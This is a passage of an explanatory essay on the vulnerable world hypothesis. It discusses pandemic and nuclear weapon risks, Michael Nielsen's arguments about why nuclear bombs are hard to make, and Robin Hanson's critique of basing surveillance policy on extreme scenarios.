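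The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and vaccines that had passed large trials were available by that December. This was very fast, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, roughly 0.2 percent of humanity. An engineered disease could be deadlier or spread before people felt ill, and an attacker could release it in many places at once. A vaccine may also never be developed. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV.

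In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons look to them much easier to make than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They may be right about the present. The checklist shows only that defenders have more opportunities to stop a pathogen than a bomb, and governments could still fail to use those opportunities.

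Failure would also do more harm, because one uncontrolled outbreak could reach the whole world. Filters and vaccines are valuable because they could make an uncontrollable disease controllable, which no existing technology can do for a nuclear explosion in a city.

### Whether it was luck that nuclear weapons are hard to make

The checklist helps with weapons that people can describe, but nobody in 1933 could have filled it in for the atomic bomb. Nielsen shows that the energy needed for so much destruction is cheap, though it is natural to assume otherwise. A kiloton is a little over four trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. He estimates that an American B83 hydrogen bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including development.

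That figure depends on a yield of up to 1.2 megatons and on an industry that already existed, so it does not mean a small group could buy a kiloton for $8,000. But it does show that the amount of energy released is not what makes a bomb expensive. The hard part is getting matter to release its energy. Even the oxygen and silicon in ordinary glass would release energy if their nuclei fused, but the nuclei repel each other so strongly that this happens naturally only in massive stars, under conditions that a battery cannot come close to producing.

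Physicists today have good reasons to think that Bostrom's bomb is impossible, but people who lived before the relevant discoveries did not. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to President Truman, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off and spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but his experience was with a different kind of explosive.

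Nielsen disputes a version of the argument, made by some people, that any simple way to cause disaster would already have caused one by accident. His example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes all the water it touches. If it were easy to form, the argument goes, it would have formed by chance long ago, and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen replies that water molecules can take so many arrangements that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them, and that someone who understood water well would not search at random.

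The same reply works for easy nukes. Suppose the bomb's design requires 20 choices with ten options each, for 10^20 possible arrangements. If people had accidentally put glass, metal and batteries together in a billion new ways every day since Volta's invention, they would have tried fewer than one in a million of them. A physicist with the right theory might find the arrangement that works in an afternoon and write instructions that anyone could follow. The argument from accidents is much stronger against a bomb with only six such choices, because people would have tried all million arrangements long ago.

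Nielsen also imagines a planet where a catastrophe is easy but nobody suspects it. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry, one of them uses a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a fire that spreads across the planet. Nielsen says he has not done the detailed calculations, so the planet may not be possible. The example still illustrates that the danger of a discovery depends on the surroundings as well as on the laws of physics.

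None of this makes another easy weapon likely, and Nielsen does not claim it does. People were lucky in the sense that they investigated the atom without knowing how hard the bomb would be. But one good outcome is weak evidence about the odds, because even if the chance of disaster had been one in ten, people would still have escaped nine times out of ten.

### Extreme cases and ordinary policy

Robin Hanson's warning in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that "bad cases make bad law" applies most strongly to basing real policy on this scenario. The easy nukes scenario assumes a perfect weapon, no defense and many willing users. Under those assumptions, almost any precaution looks reasonable, including making everyone wear a camera around their neck.

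The earlier comparison between the bombs and a tyrannical world government assumed that the bomb exists. In that case, surveillance saved lives overall unless the chance of a disastrous tyranny was above about three in four. If there is only a 1 percent chance that such a weapon will ever appear, the threshold falls below 1 percent. Nobody can estimate either probability that precisely, which supports Hanson's doubts.

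The thought experiment is still useful despite this objection. Engineers test bridges with loads they never expect them to carry, to learn which part would fail first. Imagining easy nukes can similarly show which defenses would fail first, but a government cannot work out from the result how much to spend.

Hanson suggests improving people's ability to govern well, so they can gain the benefits of more government with fewer of its harms. Other precautions also make sense even if the extreme case never happens. Cleaner indoor air would reduce ordinary flu, and faster vaccine development would help against natural epidemics. A worldwide surveillance system is harder to justify this way, because its dangers would begin as soon as someone built it, while its main benefit depends on a weapon that may never exist.
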